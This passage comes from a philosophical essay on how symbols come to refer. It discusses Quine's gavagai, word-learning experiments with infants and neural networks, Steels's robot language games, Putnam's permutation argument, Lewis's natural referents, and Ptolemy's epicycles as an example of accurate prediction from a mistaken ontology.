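Selection seems able to guarantee little more than this, which is not enough to fix reference. A perception that preserves the order of salinity levels also preserves the order of anything that rises and falls with salinity, such as the activity of a nerve in the frog's skin, so the distance problem remains. Selection also does not favour marking real differences that affect no task. H2O and Putnam's XYZ quench thirst equally well, so a population that lived with both could use one symbol for the two liquids without any disadvantage. If "water" on Earth refers only to H2O, the reason must be that H2O is the liquid people there actually dealt with, not that telling the two apart gave them an advantage.

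## A child and a group of robots: reference through learning

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine described the main difficulty for the view that learning fixes what a word refers to. He imagined a linguist trying to learn an unknown language without a dictionary or an interpreter. A rabbit runs by, and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist would probably write down "rabbit", but the word would fit the scene equally well if it meant the grass, an attached part of a rabbit, or a rabbit stage, which is a brief period in a rabbit's life.

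More experience can rule out the grass, because rabbits also run on sand and grass grows where there are no rabbits. But it can't rule out rabbit parts or rabbit stages, just as further samples couldn't separate cows from cow parts. Quine considered having the linguist point to the rabbit's ear and then to its foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. A yes would seem to exclude rabbit parts, but the linguist would first have to know which expression in the language means "the same as". If the expression the linguist used meant "belongs to the same rabbit as", someone who used "gavagai" for rabbit parts would also say yes.

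### Learning words by counting

A learner who can't tell what a word means from one scene can compare several scenes. Psychologists call this cross-situational learning. In each scene of this made-up example, the learner hears two unknown words and sees two things, with no sign of which word goes with which thing.

| Scene | Words heard | Things in view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | gavagai, blick | tree, rabbit |
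| 2 | dax, gavagai | rabbit, dog |
| 3 | blick, dax | dog, tree |

The learner can then count how many times each word occurred with each candidate.

| Word | Rabbit | Tree | Dog | Rabbit part | Rabbit stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gavagai | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| blick | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| dax | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Three scenes are enough to connect "blick" with trees and "dax" with dogs. But the columns for rabbits, rabbit parts and rabbit stages are identical, and would still be after a thousand scenes.

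Yu and Smith (2007), in *Rapid Word Learning Under Uncertainty via Cross-Situational Statistics*, tested whether people can learn this way. They showed 38 students pictures of unusual objects, such as a rasp, while a synthetic voice spoke made-up words. The students had less than six minutes to learn 18 word-picture pairs, each shown six times. They then heard one word at a time and chose among four pictures, so guessing would have given them 4.5 right answers. Students averaged more than 16 right answers after seeing two pictures at a time, more than 13 after seeing three, and almost 10 after seeing four. Just before the test, many students had insisted that they knew none of the words.

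In a second experiment, with four pictures at a time, students learned about 9.5 pairs out of 18 but only about five out of nine. Yu and Smith explain that wrong pairings recur more often in a small set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Innateness and Language* warns that more information can also make a child's task harder, because it gives the child more hypotheses to choose between. The two points are compatible, because the only candidates in the experiments were the pictures on the screen, whereas a child in a kitchen isn't given a fixed set of candidates.

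Smith and Yu (2008), in *Infants rapidly learn word-referent mappings via cross-situational statistics*, adapted the task for 55 infants aged about 12 or 14 months, who sat on their mothers' laps while the mothers kept their eyes shut. After less than four minutes with six words and six coloured shapes, 46 of the infants looked longer on average at the shape that went with the word they were hearing. Each age group reliably preferred the matching shape for four of the six words.

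Psychologists disagree about how people learn what words refer to. People might gradually strengthen many associations at once, or guess one meaning for each word and replace it when it fails. Roembke, Simonetti and colleagues (2023), in *What have we learned from 15 years of research*, favour a mixture, in which learning is mainly associative but explicit guesses influence which associations form. They also point out that most experiments use few words and test people immediately after learning.

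Someone who guesses that "gavagai" means rabbit must already be able to think about rabbits. Guessing can therefore explain how a new word attaches to a thought, but not how the thought came to be about anything. Association might not need such thoughts, because it could link the sound of a word directly to a visual pattern. A machine that starts with no concepts is a useful test of how much association can explain.

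### Sixty-one hours of one child's life

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on recordings from a camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours of video, about 1 per cent of the child's waking life over that period, contained 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, such as "Want a bit more on your spoon?"

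One part of the network turns a video frame into a list of 512 numbers. It had already learned to process images from this child's video, without words. Another part has a list of 512 numbers for each word and averages them to represent an utterance. Training then repeats three steps:

1. Take a small batch of frames, each with an utterance from about the same moment.
2. Calculate how similar every frame's list is to every utterance's list.
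3. Adjust the word lists and the last layer of the image part, so that frames become more similar to their own utterances and less similar to the others.

Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, give the formula for this contrastive training. If s(i, j) is the similarity between frame i and utterance j, the penalty for frame i is

−log [ exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ) ]

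where τ is a constant, set at 0.07, that controls how much small differences in similarity matter. Suppose a frame showing a ball has a similarity of 0.3 to its own utterance, and 0.2 and 0.1 to two others. The fraction in brackets is then 0.77 and the penalty 0.26. If all three similarities were equal, the fraction would be one-third and the penalty 1.10. The program also calculates a penalty for each utterance compared with all the frames, and averages the two kinds. Nobody tells the network which word in an utterance matters, or that the frame contains objects.

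To test the network, Vong and colleagues gave it a word such as "ball" and four frames from the child's video, only one of which showed a ball. They counted the frame it rated most similar to the word as its answer. On 22 common words it was right 61.6 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. A version trained on randomly mismatched frames and utterances scored 26.7 per cent, so the network's success depended on what the child saw when people spoke. CLIP, a similar network trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored only 66.7 per cent on the same test.

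The network did much worse with pictures of single objects on a white background. It scored 34.7 per cent on 64 words tested this way, while CLIP, which had trained on pictures of this kind, scored 99.4 per cent. The network did especially badly on "hand", even in the child's own video. People had mostly said "hand" while the child was playing with sand, so the network associated both words with sand.

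### Later tests of the result

Vong and Lake repeated the experiment with all three children in the same collection of recordings, using software to transcribe about 500 hours of video. On 41 words, the best network for each child scored 51, 49 and 43 per cent. The lowest score was for a child whose parents often talked to each other about things the child couldn't see. A network trained on one set of videos of the original child and tested on another scored 57.1 per cent, so it hadn't just memorised particular scenes. Training on about three and a half times as much video of that child as in the 2024 study raised the score only slightly, to 63.2 per cent.

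The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argues in *The successes and failures of Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) that such results can't show whether children need inborn knowledge of language, because networks and children learn in conditions that are too different. A child, for instance, lives through each day once, whereas the original network could go through its shuffled recordings up to 400 times.

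Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, responded by training a network on the video in its original order, in one pass. It scored 43.4 per cent, against 27.5 per cent for a simpler one-pass method and 57.3 per cent for the old method of shuffling and repetition. This only partly answers Bowers, because the new network stored much of the recording and trained on it repeatedly. When the team cut the network's video memory from 60 to 12 per cent of the recording, its best score fell from 45 to 38.5 per cent.

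Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) pose a more serious challenge in *EgoBabyVLM*, which used 863 hours of video from many children. On a two-choice test, where guessing would score 50 per cent, one kind of network scored 53.6 per cent and another 50.5. The researchers attribute the low scores to the weak match between what people say and what the camera shows. As a check, they trained the first kind of network on captioned photographs, and it scored 66.5 per cent. When they deliberately mismatched three-quarters of the captions, it still scored 61.2 per cent, but when they mismatched all of them, it fell to the level of guessing.

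Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience*, used CLIP to measure how closely speech matched what children saw in recordings from 19 children. On average, only 12.64 per cent of utterances closely matched what was in view. The true figure may be somewhat higher, since people could match some utterances and frames that CLIP scored as unrelated. But plenty of ordinary speech is about things out of view, such as "when we go back to Ohio, you'll see lots of cows", which doesn't help a learner connect the word "cows" with anything in the living room.

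These results conflict less than they seem to, because the earlier tests used common nouns and frames from the home where the network had trained, while Lin and colleagues included rare words, adjectives, grammar and pictures in unfamiliar styles. The evidence so far suggests only that association alone can connect many of a household's most common nouns with how the things usually look there. It doesn't show that association could produce the vocabulary of a two-year-old, who understands about 300 words on average, according to Vong and colleagues, and can recognise a spoon in someone else's kitchen.

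Built-in preferences might help. *Objects Before Words* (Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues, 2026) added software that divides each frame into regions and tracks them briefly, so that the network could match an utterance with an object instead of the whole scene. On 15 words the score rose from 70.2 to 72.8 per cent. "Hand" improved from 23 to 31 per cent and "foot" from 26 to 39, but "ball" fell from 86 to 75. These are small changes from single training runs. Still, a learner would need a preference for whole objects that last through time to guess "rabbit" before "rabbit part" or "rabbit stage". Such a preference explains why learners agree, though Quine could reply that agreement in behaviour doesn't settle which of these the word means.

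### Robots that invent their own words

The child in the recordings was learning a language that other people already spoke. In the late 1990s the computer scientist Luc Steels investigated whether a population of machines could develop one from scratch. In his Talking Heads experiment, the "heads" were movable cameras facing a whiteboard with coloured shapes on it. Pairs of software agents took turns using the cameras to play a guessing game.

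In each round, the speaker picks a shape and looks for a category that distinguishes it from the others on the board, such as blue or on the left. If the speaker has no suitable category, it makes one by dividing up a range of values, such as horizontal position. It then says the word it associates most strongly with that category, or invents a word if it has none. The hearer works out which shape the word fits best and points to it. If the hearer is right, both agents strengthen their link between the word and the category and weaken competing links. If not, the speaker points to the shape it picked, and the hearer revises its guess about what the word means.

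At first the agents use many different words for similar categories. A word that happens to succeed slightly more often gets stronger, so agents use it more and others learn it. Skyrms's populations settle on a signal in a similar way, but Steels's agents change by learning, and they have to create the categories as well as the words. In later experiments with colours, agents also adjusted a category after using it successfully. Agents who talked to one another ended up with more similar categories than agents who learned alone.

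The gavagai problem also arises in the game. If the only blue shape on the board is also the only circle, the speaker may mean "blue" while the hearer understands "circular", and the round still succeeds. A later board with a blue square will expose the difference, but no board can separate categories that always occur together.

Steels announced in the title of a 2008 chapter that the symbol grounding problem had been solved. He argued that researchers now knew how to build groups of robots that create their own symbols and connect them to the world through their own cameras and interactions, without a programmer assigning the meanings. Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, describes the claim more cautiously, as a solution "to some extent".

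One objection is that the programmers supplied the goal. The agents play because their program makes them, and pointing to the same shape counts as success because the programmers wrote a rule that strengthens links when it happens. On a strict reading of Taddeo and Floridi's zero semantical commitment condition, the agents' symbols therefore don't count as grounded. Also, nothing happens to an agent that loses, whereas a vervet monkey that misunderstands an alarm call may be eaten.

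This objection shows that the agents have no interests of their own, but it doesn't show that their words get their referents from the programmers. The rule for success doesn't mention blue, and nobody could have predicted which word the agents would use for it. Evolution also gave animals goals they didn't choose. Steels seems to have explained how a group can agree on what its words refer to, given a standard of success. He hasn't explained what would make success matter to a robot, but that may be a separate problem from reference.

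### Dretske's learning period

In the guessing game, a failure leads to more learning, so a mistake can change what a word means. This raises the question of whether a learner has got a word wrong or the word has acquired a different meaning. Dretske meant his learning period to answer this by dividing a symbol's history into the time during learning and the time after.

Suppose a teacher corrects a child's use of "horse" until only horses trigger the symbol. On Dretske's account, the information the symbol carries at that stage fixes its content. If the child sees a cow at dusk after the lessons have ended and thinks "horse", the thought is false, because the symbol's meaning was already fixed. Dretske thus avoids the disjunction problem, in which the symbol would mean "horse or cow at dusk".

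Fodor objected in 1984 that the boundary is arbitrary. Children don't change suddenly when a teacher stops correcting them, and people go on correcting one another all their lives. If the learning period had lasted one day longer and included the cow, the symbol would mean *horse or cow*, and the child would have made no mistake. Fodor also argued that a cow wandering past at dusk during the lessons would presumably have triggered the symbol too. So the child learned a response to both animals, even though the teacher showed only one. This second objection seems stronger, because it would apply even if learning ended at a precise moment. The theory also assigns no content to unlearned signals, such as the toad's response to wormlike shapes.

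The network that learned from the child's video did stop learning at a precise moment, when the researchers stopped adjusting it. But Dretske's condition still gives the wrong result. The network often received "ball" when no ball was in view, so the word never carried the information that one was present. If we relax the condition so that a word means whatever it went with most often, "hand" means *sand*.

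### Matching words and referring to things

By the standard of English, the network made a mistake about "hand". But its training rewarded it for matching utterances with the frames that accompanied them, and sand did appear in frames that accompanied "hand". If a history of selection gives internal states their content, as Coelho Mollo and Millière propose, and this training is the relevant history, then the network did what it was selected to do, and it was wrong only by comparison with how people use the word.

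The network might choose the right frame for "crib" because it recognises the wall behind the crib. Vong and colleagues checked which parts of an image influenced its choices, and found that the ball or the car often did, but the cat or the paper sometimes did not. The network also did better than guessing on 58 of 64 words when the objects were shown on white backgrounds, which suggests that it had learned something about the objects themselves. But it had only ever dealt with images, and nothing in its training depended on whether a frame came from a ball, a photograph of a ball or an accurate computer graphic. There is therefore little reason to say that "ball" refers to balls and not to a kind of image, and "correlation" seems a better description than "reference" for what this network learned.

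The case that Steels's agents refer to things in the world is stronger. Their two cameras view the board from different places and receive different images, so the agents can't succeed by agreeing on an image. They share the shape on the board, and a round succeeds only if both agents pick it out. This at least partly answers the distance problem, which no score on a matching test can do.

Parents and children see the same toys from different sides, which gives a child one check on what a word refers to. Asking for things and being given them provides a stronger check. A child who asks for a ball wants something that rolls, and a picture of a ball doesn't roll. If the child calls sand "hand", the mistake will eventually show when someone asks to hold the child's hand and is given sand. These exchanges can connect "ball" with the ball instead of its image, and "hand" with hands instead of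 sand. They can't separate rabbits from rabbit parts or rabbit stages, because nobody can hand over a rabbit without also handing over its parts and a stage of it.

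## A cat on a mat: can structure alone fix what symbols refer to?

Handing someone a rabbit can't show whether "gavagai" means *rabbit* or *rabbit part*, but perhaps the rest of the language can. Every true sentence that contains a word limits what the word can stand for. If "Horses are animals" and "Riders sit on horses" are both true, whatever "horse" refers to must be related in the right ways to whatever "animal", "rider" and "sit on" refer to. A few million such sentences might leave only one possibility for each word. A symbol's place among all the others would then be enough to fix its referent, without causes, selection or correction.

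### Scrambled labels and a lost language

Armstrong, who explained the grounding of human symbols by evolution, has also considered this possibility. He starts from CYC, a project that tried to build an artificial intelligence by storing facts as sentences, such as that all trees are plants and that Bill Clinton belongs to the collection of US presidents. Anyone who reads these sentences thinks of the real Bill Clinton, so Armstrong imagines replacing the labels with unrelated words. For example, "Bill Clinton" becomes "solar radiation" and "belongs" becomes "waxes". An outsider then has only the pattern of the sentences to work from. Armstrong suggests that if the database is large and complicated enough, there may be only one sensible way to connect its labels to the world. He would define "sensible" with a complexity prior, a rule that gives simpler hypotheses a higher probability before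 anyone looks at the evidence.

Armstrong's other example is a detailed encyclopaedia in Linear A, a script from ancient Crete that nobody can read. The encyclopaedia is almost useless until someone finds a short text in both Linear A and English. This key contains few facts, but it makes all the facts in the encyclopaedia available. Armstrong compares the encyclopaedia with an equally long string of random signs. A key that turned them into an encyclopaedia would have to contain nearly all the facts itself. A short key works for the real encyclopaedia because its author's symbols were connected to the same world as the reader's.

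Structure can also provide evidence without a key. Suppose a linguist has narrowed "gavagai" down to *rabbit* or *cooked meal*, and suspects that another word, "snark", means *fur*. If speakers almost always expect a snark where there is a gavagai, *rabbit* becomes more likely. If they almost never do, *cooked meal* becomes more likely. But the linguist, much like Harnad's decipherers, starts with a short list of candidates and a guess about "snark", and the scrambled database comes with neither.

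### Putnam's permutation argument

Putnam argued that no amount of structure can fix what symbols refer to. His argument is easiest to follow in a world that contains only a cat, a mat and a cherry. The cat is on the mat, nothing else is on anything, and only the cat is furry. An interpretation of the language lists the things each noun or adjective applies to and the pairs of things each relation word connects.

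We can assign each object a substitute: the cherry for the cat, the cat for the mat, and the mat for the cherry. We then replace each object in the ordinary interpretation with its substitute.

| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "cat" | the cat | the cherry |
| "mat" | the mat | the cat |
| "cherry" | the cherry | the mat |
| "furry" | the cat | the cherry |
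| "is on" | the cat to the mat | the cherry to the cat |

In the permuted interpretation, every expression stands for something different, yet each sentence is true or false as before. For example, "is on" connects the cherry to the cat, regardless of their positions.

| Sentence | Ordinary interpretation | Permuted interpretation | Truth value in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat is on a mat. | "Is on" connects the cat to the mat. | "Is on" connects the cherry to the cat. | True |
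| A cherry is on a mat. | It doesn't connect the cherry to the mat. | It doesn't connect the mat to the cat. | False |
| Every cat is furry. | "Furry" applies to the cat. | "Furry" applies to the cherry. | True |
| Nothing is on a cherry. | "Is on" connects nothing to the cherry. | "Is on" connects nothing to the mat. | True |

Longer sentences don't fix what the words refer to either. If π(x) is the substitute for x, then "cat" applies to x in the ordinary interpretation exactly when it applies to π(x) in the permuted one, and "is on" connects x to y exactly when it connects π(x) to π(y). "Not" and "and" depend only on whether the sentences they combine are true, and "some" and "every" cover the same three objects in both interpretations. So every sentence built from these words keeps its truth value. This holds for all six arrangements of three objects, two of which move every object, and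 for all 3,628,800 arrangements of ten.

Putnam's own example keeps the ordinary meaning of "on" and covers all possible worlds. He defines cats* and mats* differently for three kinds of world. In worlds like ours, where some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree, cats* are cherries and mats* are trees. Where some cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, cats* are cats and mats* are mats. Where no cat is on a mat, cats* are cherries and mats* are quarks, so no cat* is on a mat*, because no cherry is on a quark. "A cat* is on a mat*" is therefore true in exactly the worlds where a cat is on a mat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* notes that one can reinterpret every other predicate in a similar way. So we couldn't tell from the truth values of all sentences in all possible worlds whether "cat" refers to cats or cats*.

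PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument* explains that Putnam used the threat of indeterminate reference against metaphysical realists, who think that even an ideal theory could be false, for instance if we were all brains in vats. He didn't conclude that nobody knows what "cat" refers to. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The incoherence of metaphysical realism*, he held that "cherry" simply refers to cherries for people who speak the language, and that it makes no sense for them to ask how to pick out the right interpretation.

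Some philosophers accept that there is no fact about whether "London" refers to London or to Sydney. *The Price of Inscrutability* argues that we should reject this view, because an extended permutation argument would also imply that nothing guarantees that a word keeps the same referent from one step of an inference to the next.

### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman had already shown in 1928 that any collection of objects can be related in a way that fits a given structure, as long as there are enough of them. He was criticising Bertrand Russell, who thought that we know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions.

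The description "one thing is on a second, which is on a third" fits a cat on a mat on a floor. But if "is on" can stand for any relation, the description also fits the Moon, a teaspoon and the Eiffel Tower. We can let "is on" stand for a list of two pairs, the Moon with the teaspoon and the teaspoon with the Eiffel Tower. We could do the same with any three objects, so all we can learn from the description is that the world contains at least three.

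Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, credits Newman with anticipating Putnam's argument. Lewis says that any consistent theory is true under some interpretation, provided the world contains enough things. Armstrong's scrambled database could therefore be interpreted as describing the pebbles on a beach, if there were enough pebbles.

Newman's result depends on letting relation words stand for arbitrary lists. In the three-object world, "A cat is on a mat" becomes false if the nouns change but "is on" keeps its ordinary meaning, because the cherry isn't on the cat. Putnam's second version keeps "on" fixed but lets its nouns switch in reference arbitrarily between cats and cherries from one world to another. Anyone who thinks structure can fix reference therefore needs a reason to rule out arbitrary lists and switches.

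### Lewis's natural referents

Lewis agrees that reference needs some further constraint. If words referred to whatever made our whole theory of the world true, we could hardly ever be wrong, which he finds incredible. One obvious constraint is causal, so that "cat" has to refer to something that causes people to use the word. Putnam's answer to all such proposals was that once we write the constraint down, it is just another part of our theory, and a permutation can reinterpret "causes" along with all the other words.

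Lewis replies that the constraint requires an interpretation to assign to "cat" things that really do cause the word's use, not just to make our sentences about causation come out true. A critic can keep asking what "cause" refers to, and no answer will satisfy them, but Lewis remarks that "truth is one thing, winning disputations is another." His reply seems right, and it also protects accounts based on natural selection or learning, because their defenders appeal to what actually happened to frogs and children, not to sentences about it.

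The constraint Lewis favours concerns the referents. He takes it from the philosopher G. H. Merrill, who recommended it to realists but was not a realist. Most collections of things are arbitrary, and only a few correspond to real similarities and differences. These natural collections are more eligible as referents than the rest. Eligibility comes in degrees. Silver things, for example, form a more natural group than metal things, which form a more natural group than green things. Lewis also makes up an object from the coffee in his cup, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. It ranks near the bottom, but it is still eligible enough for him to refer to it.

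For Lewis, the correct interpretation strikes the best balance between eligibility, or the naturalness of the referents, and making what people say true. Philosophers now call this view reference magnetism, since natural things seem to attract words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that a reply like Lewis's works against the permutation argument. Cherries are about as natural as cats, so the problem with a permuted interpretation must lie in the relation it assigns to "is on". In a world with many cats, the interpretation would match each cat with a particular cherry and each mat with a particular tree. "Is on" would then relate a cherry to a tree whenever the corresponding cat was on the corresponding mat, even if the cherry and the tree were otherwise unrelated.

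This is the philosophical form of the idea that grounded symbols require a correct ontology, although Lewis doesn't require all of a user's ontology to be correct. People talked about cats and stars long before they had words for the properties of quarks. Even Ptolemy, who predicted the planets' positions using circles that don't exist, could presumably refer to Mars.

Naturalness also helps with some cases that are difficult for other accounts. Harnad relied on people's intentions to explain why "gold" doesn't refer to fool's gold, whereas Lewis could say that gold is a more natural referent than a category that includes both. *Horse* is likewise more natural than *horse or cow*, much as in Rupert's theory of natural kinds. But Lewis admits that rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts seem only slightly less eligible than rabbits, if at all.

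### Who decides what is natural?

Lewis thinks that physicists discover the most natural properties, such as mass and charge, and that other properties are more natural the shorter the chain of definitions connecting them to these. Defining cats, pencils and puddles takes long chains, but Lewis thinks defining arbitrary collections takes far longer ones.

This is uncertain because nobody has defined "cat" in terms of mass and charge. Some much shorter definitions pick out groups that interest nobody, such as things that weigh more than four kilograms. Lewis can answer that this group fits very badly with what people say about cats. But then the outcome depends on how much fit counts relative to naturalness, which he concedes is vague.

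Armstrong's complexity prior has a similar problem, since a description is short only in a particular vocabulary. In English, "cat" is short and the definition of "cat*" is long. In a language with basic words for cats* and mats*, the definition of "cat" could be the long one. To get the sensible grounding, Armstrong has to measure simplicity in a vocabulary that already divides the world in roughly the right way, so the prior doesn't explain where the preference for natural referents comes from.

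Even if some groups are natural, we still need a reason why words would refer to them. Lewis can't reply that speakers intend their words to have natural referents, because Putnam would count that intention as more theory. He holds instead that what we say and think settles neither what we refer to nor how reference is fixed. This leaves unexplained why words would refer to natural groups. One possible explanation is that words for natural kinds are more useful. Pieces of gold share a density and a melting point, so someone who has tested one piece can predict how the next will behave. But then usefulness, learning and selection explain much of why words refer as they do, and they sometimes favour other groupings. Gardeners call a plant a weed because they don't want it, so "weed" doesn't refer to a botanical family. Naturalness seems more convincing as a way of choosing between referents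 that fit people's use of a word about equally well than as a complete account of reference.

### Matching words to pictures without examples

Putnam's argument concerns what structure can guarantee, but researchers have tested what it can do in practice. They use neural networks that represent words or pictures as lists of numbers, called embeddings. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar embeddings, and so do pictures that look alike. If both sets of embeddings reflect the same world, it may be possible to match words to pictures by comparing the similarities within each set, without any examples of words paired with pictures.

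A made-up example shows how this works. The three pictures, A, B and C, have no labels.

| Words | Similarity | Pictures | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | 0.8 | A, C | 0.7 |
| dog, aeroplane | 0.3 | B, C | 0.4 |
| cat, aeroplane | 0.1 | A, B | 0.2 |

"Dog" belongs to the two most similar pairs of words, and C belongs to the two most similar pairs of pictures, so C is the dog. A must then be the cat and B the aeroplane. None of the other five matchings puts the pairs in the same order of similarity. But if cats and dogs were equally similar to aeroplanes in both sets, swapping A and C would fit just as well.

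Roads and Love (2019), in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, tested whether better-fitting matchings are also more accurate. They took embeddings from a large collection of web text and from about nine million labelled photographs, then compared thousands of matchings of known accuracy. Across all the concepts the two sets shared, the correlation between fit and accuracy was 0.99. The correlation rose with the number of concepts, from 0.16 with ten to 0.67 with 30, 0.96 with 100 and 0.98 with 300. This supports Armstrong's guess that a larger database has fewer sensible groundings. Some wrong matchings still fitted better than the right one, especially when there were few concepts. Confusing similar things, such as a pear and an apple, reduced the fit far less than confusing a pear with a violin.

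Roads and Love didn't look for a way to find the best matching. *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (2023) reports that several existing algorithms failed to find it. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, succeeded on some small problems by averaging the embeddings for each category and searching for the matching that best preserved the distances between categories. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, report that this method matched up to 100 per cent of categories correctly when there were ten. It also correctly classified 51.1 per cent of the pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten categories, where guessing would score 10 per cent.

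Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, no longer needed to know which pictures or texts belonged to the same category. Their program works in three steps:

1. Sort the pictures into 30 clusters and the texts into another 30, and match the clusters by their similarities to one another.
2. Use these rough matches to rotate the picture embeddings into line with the text embeddings.
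3. Match individual pictures and texts, adjust the rotation, and repeat 100 times.

On average, this program classified 47.4 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. With the pair of networks from the 2025 study, it scored 69.1 per cent, while the older method scored 37.3 per cent in the same comparison. It was much worse at finding the caption for a particular photograph. On average, it ranked 15.4 per cent of the captions above the right one, compared with 0.06 per cent for CLIP, which was trained on images with their captions.

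In *From Pairwise to Collective*, Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) combined seven vision networks and three language networks before matching. When they matched each pair of networks separately, 68 of 105 attempts failed, meaning the program ranked more than 5 per cent of captions above the right one. With the combined networks, none failed, and the average error fell from 14.57 to 0.99 per cent. But average accuracy over ten classification tests rose only from 10.9 to 19.6 per cent.

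These programs succeed because they measure similarity the same way for words and pictures, and are built on the assumption that similar words go with similar pictures. This removes the freedom that Putnam and Newman exploited. If a program could reinterpret "similar" for the pictures, every matching would fit. The experiments therefore show how much structure can do once something has fixed a relation between words and pictures, but not what fixes it.

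They also assume that the two sets concern roughly the same things. Schnaus and colleagues usually drew their pictures and captions from a single collection, though they never paired a picture with its own caption. When they took the captions from a different collection, the average error rose from 15.4 to 23.6 per cent. It is also not possible to determine reliably from unmatched data whether two sets are similar enough to match, because the usual measures of similarity require matched examples. Yin and colleagues found that a matching can fit well and still be wrong, which makes it hard in practice to recognise the correct grounding by its fit.

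Some researchers think that separately trained networks have similar embeddings because they are all approaching a fundamental description of reality. That would support Lewis's view, but Ramidi and Scharp don't think the similarity shows this. People took the photographs and wrote the texts the networks were trained on, and both reflect human senses and interests, as well as conditions on Earth. The similarity could show that people divide up the world consistently without showing that those divisions exist in the world itself.

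Even a perfect matching would only connect words with pictures, which leaves the distance problem unsolved. A few known pairs don't solve it either, but they make structure much more useful. With 20 known pairs, the method of Schnaus and colleagues equalled or beat five of seven rival methods that were given 1,000. Like Armstrong's bilingual text, the 20 pairs give access to far more information than they contain, but they come from people who can already recognise what is in the pictures.

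## Ptolemy's epicycles: accurate prediction from a mistaken ontology

Even a program that matched every word to the right picture could share its makers' mistakes about what exists. Armstrong argued about this kind of mistake with a commenter on his blog post replying to Searle. He had suggested that human symbols correspond to real things because creatures with badly grounded symbols died out. The commenter answered that this explains only predictive accuracy. In the commenter's view, grounding requires being right about what the world contains, which varies independently of predictive accuracy, so a creature can predict well while badly misunderstanding what exists.

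Armstrong doubted that a model could predict accurately if its symbols were badly ungrounded. He thought this was less likely the more complicated the model and its world were, and the more the model improved by correcting its own mistakes. A wrong model that always behaved like the right one would require a huge coincidence, and he thought it would be no different from the right model with other labels. The commenter objected that two equally accurate models can differ in structure as well as in labels. The main example was Ptolemy's astronomy, which can be made as accurate as anyone likes by adding epicycles, though epicycles don't exist.

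### Mars seen from Earth

Ptolemy, working in the second century, put Earth at rest. In the simplest form of his model, Mars moves around a small circle, the epicycle, while the centre of that circle moves around a larger one, the deferent, with Earth in the middle. This explains why Mars, which usually drifts eastwards against the stars, reverses direction for some weeks about every two years.

Now suppose instead that Earth and Mars both circle the Sun at constant speeds. Earth's distance from the Sun is 1 astronomical unit and Mars's is 1.52. One way to get from Earth to Mars is to go to the Sun first and then from the Sun to Mars. Taking the two steps in the other order leads to the same place:

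(Earth to Sun) + (Sun to Mars) = (Sun to Mars) + (Earth to Sun)

On the right-hand side, the first step starts from Earth, is 1.52 units long and turns once in a Martian year, so it is Ptolemy's deferent. The second step is 1 unit long and turns once in an Earth year, so it is his epicycle. The blog post *From Kepler to Ptolemy 2* (2024) describes the equivalence as a change in the order of addition.

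The table covers the period around Mars's opposition, when Earth passes between Mars and the Sun. Each pair of numbers gives distances in two perpendicular directions, the first along the line from the Sun through both planets at opposition.

| Days from opposition | Deferent (Sun to Mars) | Epicycle (Earth to Sun) | Sum (Earth to Mars) | Direction of Mars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −30 | (1.46, −0.41) | (−0.87, 0.49) | (0.59, 0.08) | 8° |
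| 0 | (1.52, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0.52, 0) | 0° |
| 30 | (1.46, 0.41) | (−0.87, −0.49) | (0.59, −0.08) | −8° |
| 90 | (1.03, 1.11) | (−0.02, −1.00) | (1.01, 0.11) | 6° |

Seen from Earth, Mars moves backwards 16 degrees in 60 days and then forwards again. Ptolemy's model and the Sun-centred model both give these figures, because the epicycle's rotation reproduces the effect of Earth's motion around the Sun.

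Ptolemy's measurements fit this explanation. He gave every deferent a radius of 60 and Mars's epicycle a radius of 39.5. According to the lecture notes *Ancient Astronomy*, the modern distances imply about 39.4. But he could observe only a planet's direction. Gallavotti (2008) points out in *Quasi periodic motions from Hipparchus to Kolmogorov* that this allowed an astronomer to choose a different scale for each planet. If we rescale the models so that the epicycles of Mars, Jupiter and Saturn all have a radius of 1, their deferents have radii of 1.52, 5.22 and 9.23. The planets' distances from the Sun are 1.52, 5.20 and 9.54 astronomical units.

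Earth's motion also shows up in the planets' timing. In 79 years Mars goes around the zodiac 42 times and turns back 37 times, and these two counts add up to the number of years. The same is true of Jupiter (6 and 65 in 71 years) and Saturn (2 and 57 in 59). This has to happen in a Sun-centred system, because a planet turns back each time Earth overtakes it, but Ptolemy had to build it in as a rule. Scholz (2022), in *From heliocentrism to epicycles*, suspects that Greek astronomers first arrived at epicycles by working out how a Sun-centred system would look from Earth, and that later astronomers no longer knew of the connection. He admits that the historical evidence is sparse.

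### Is it only a matter of labels?

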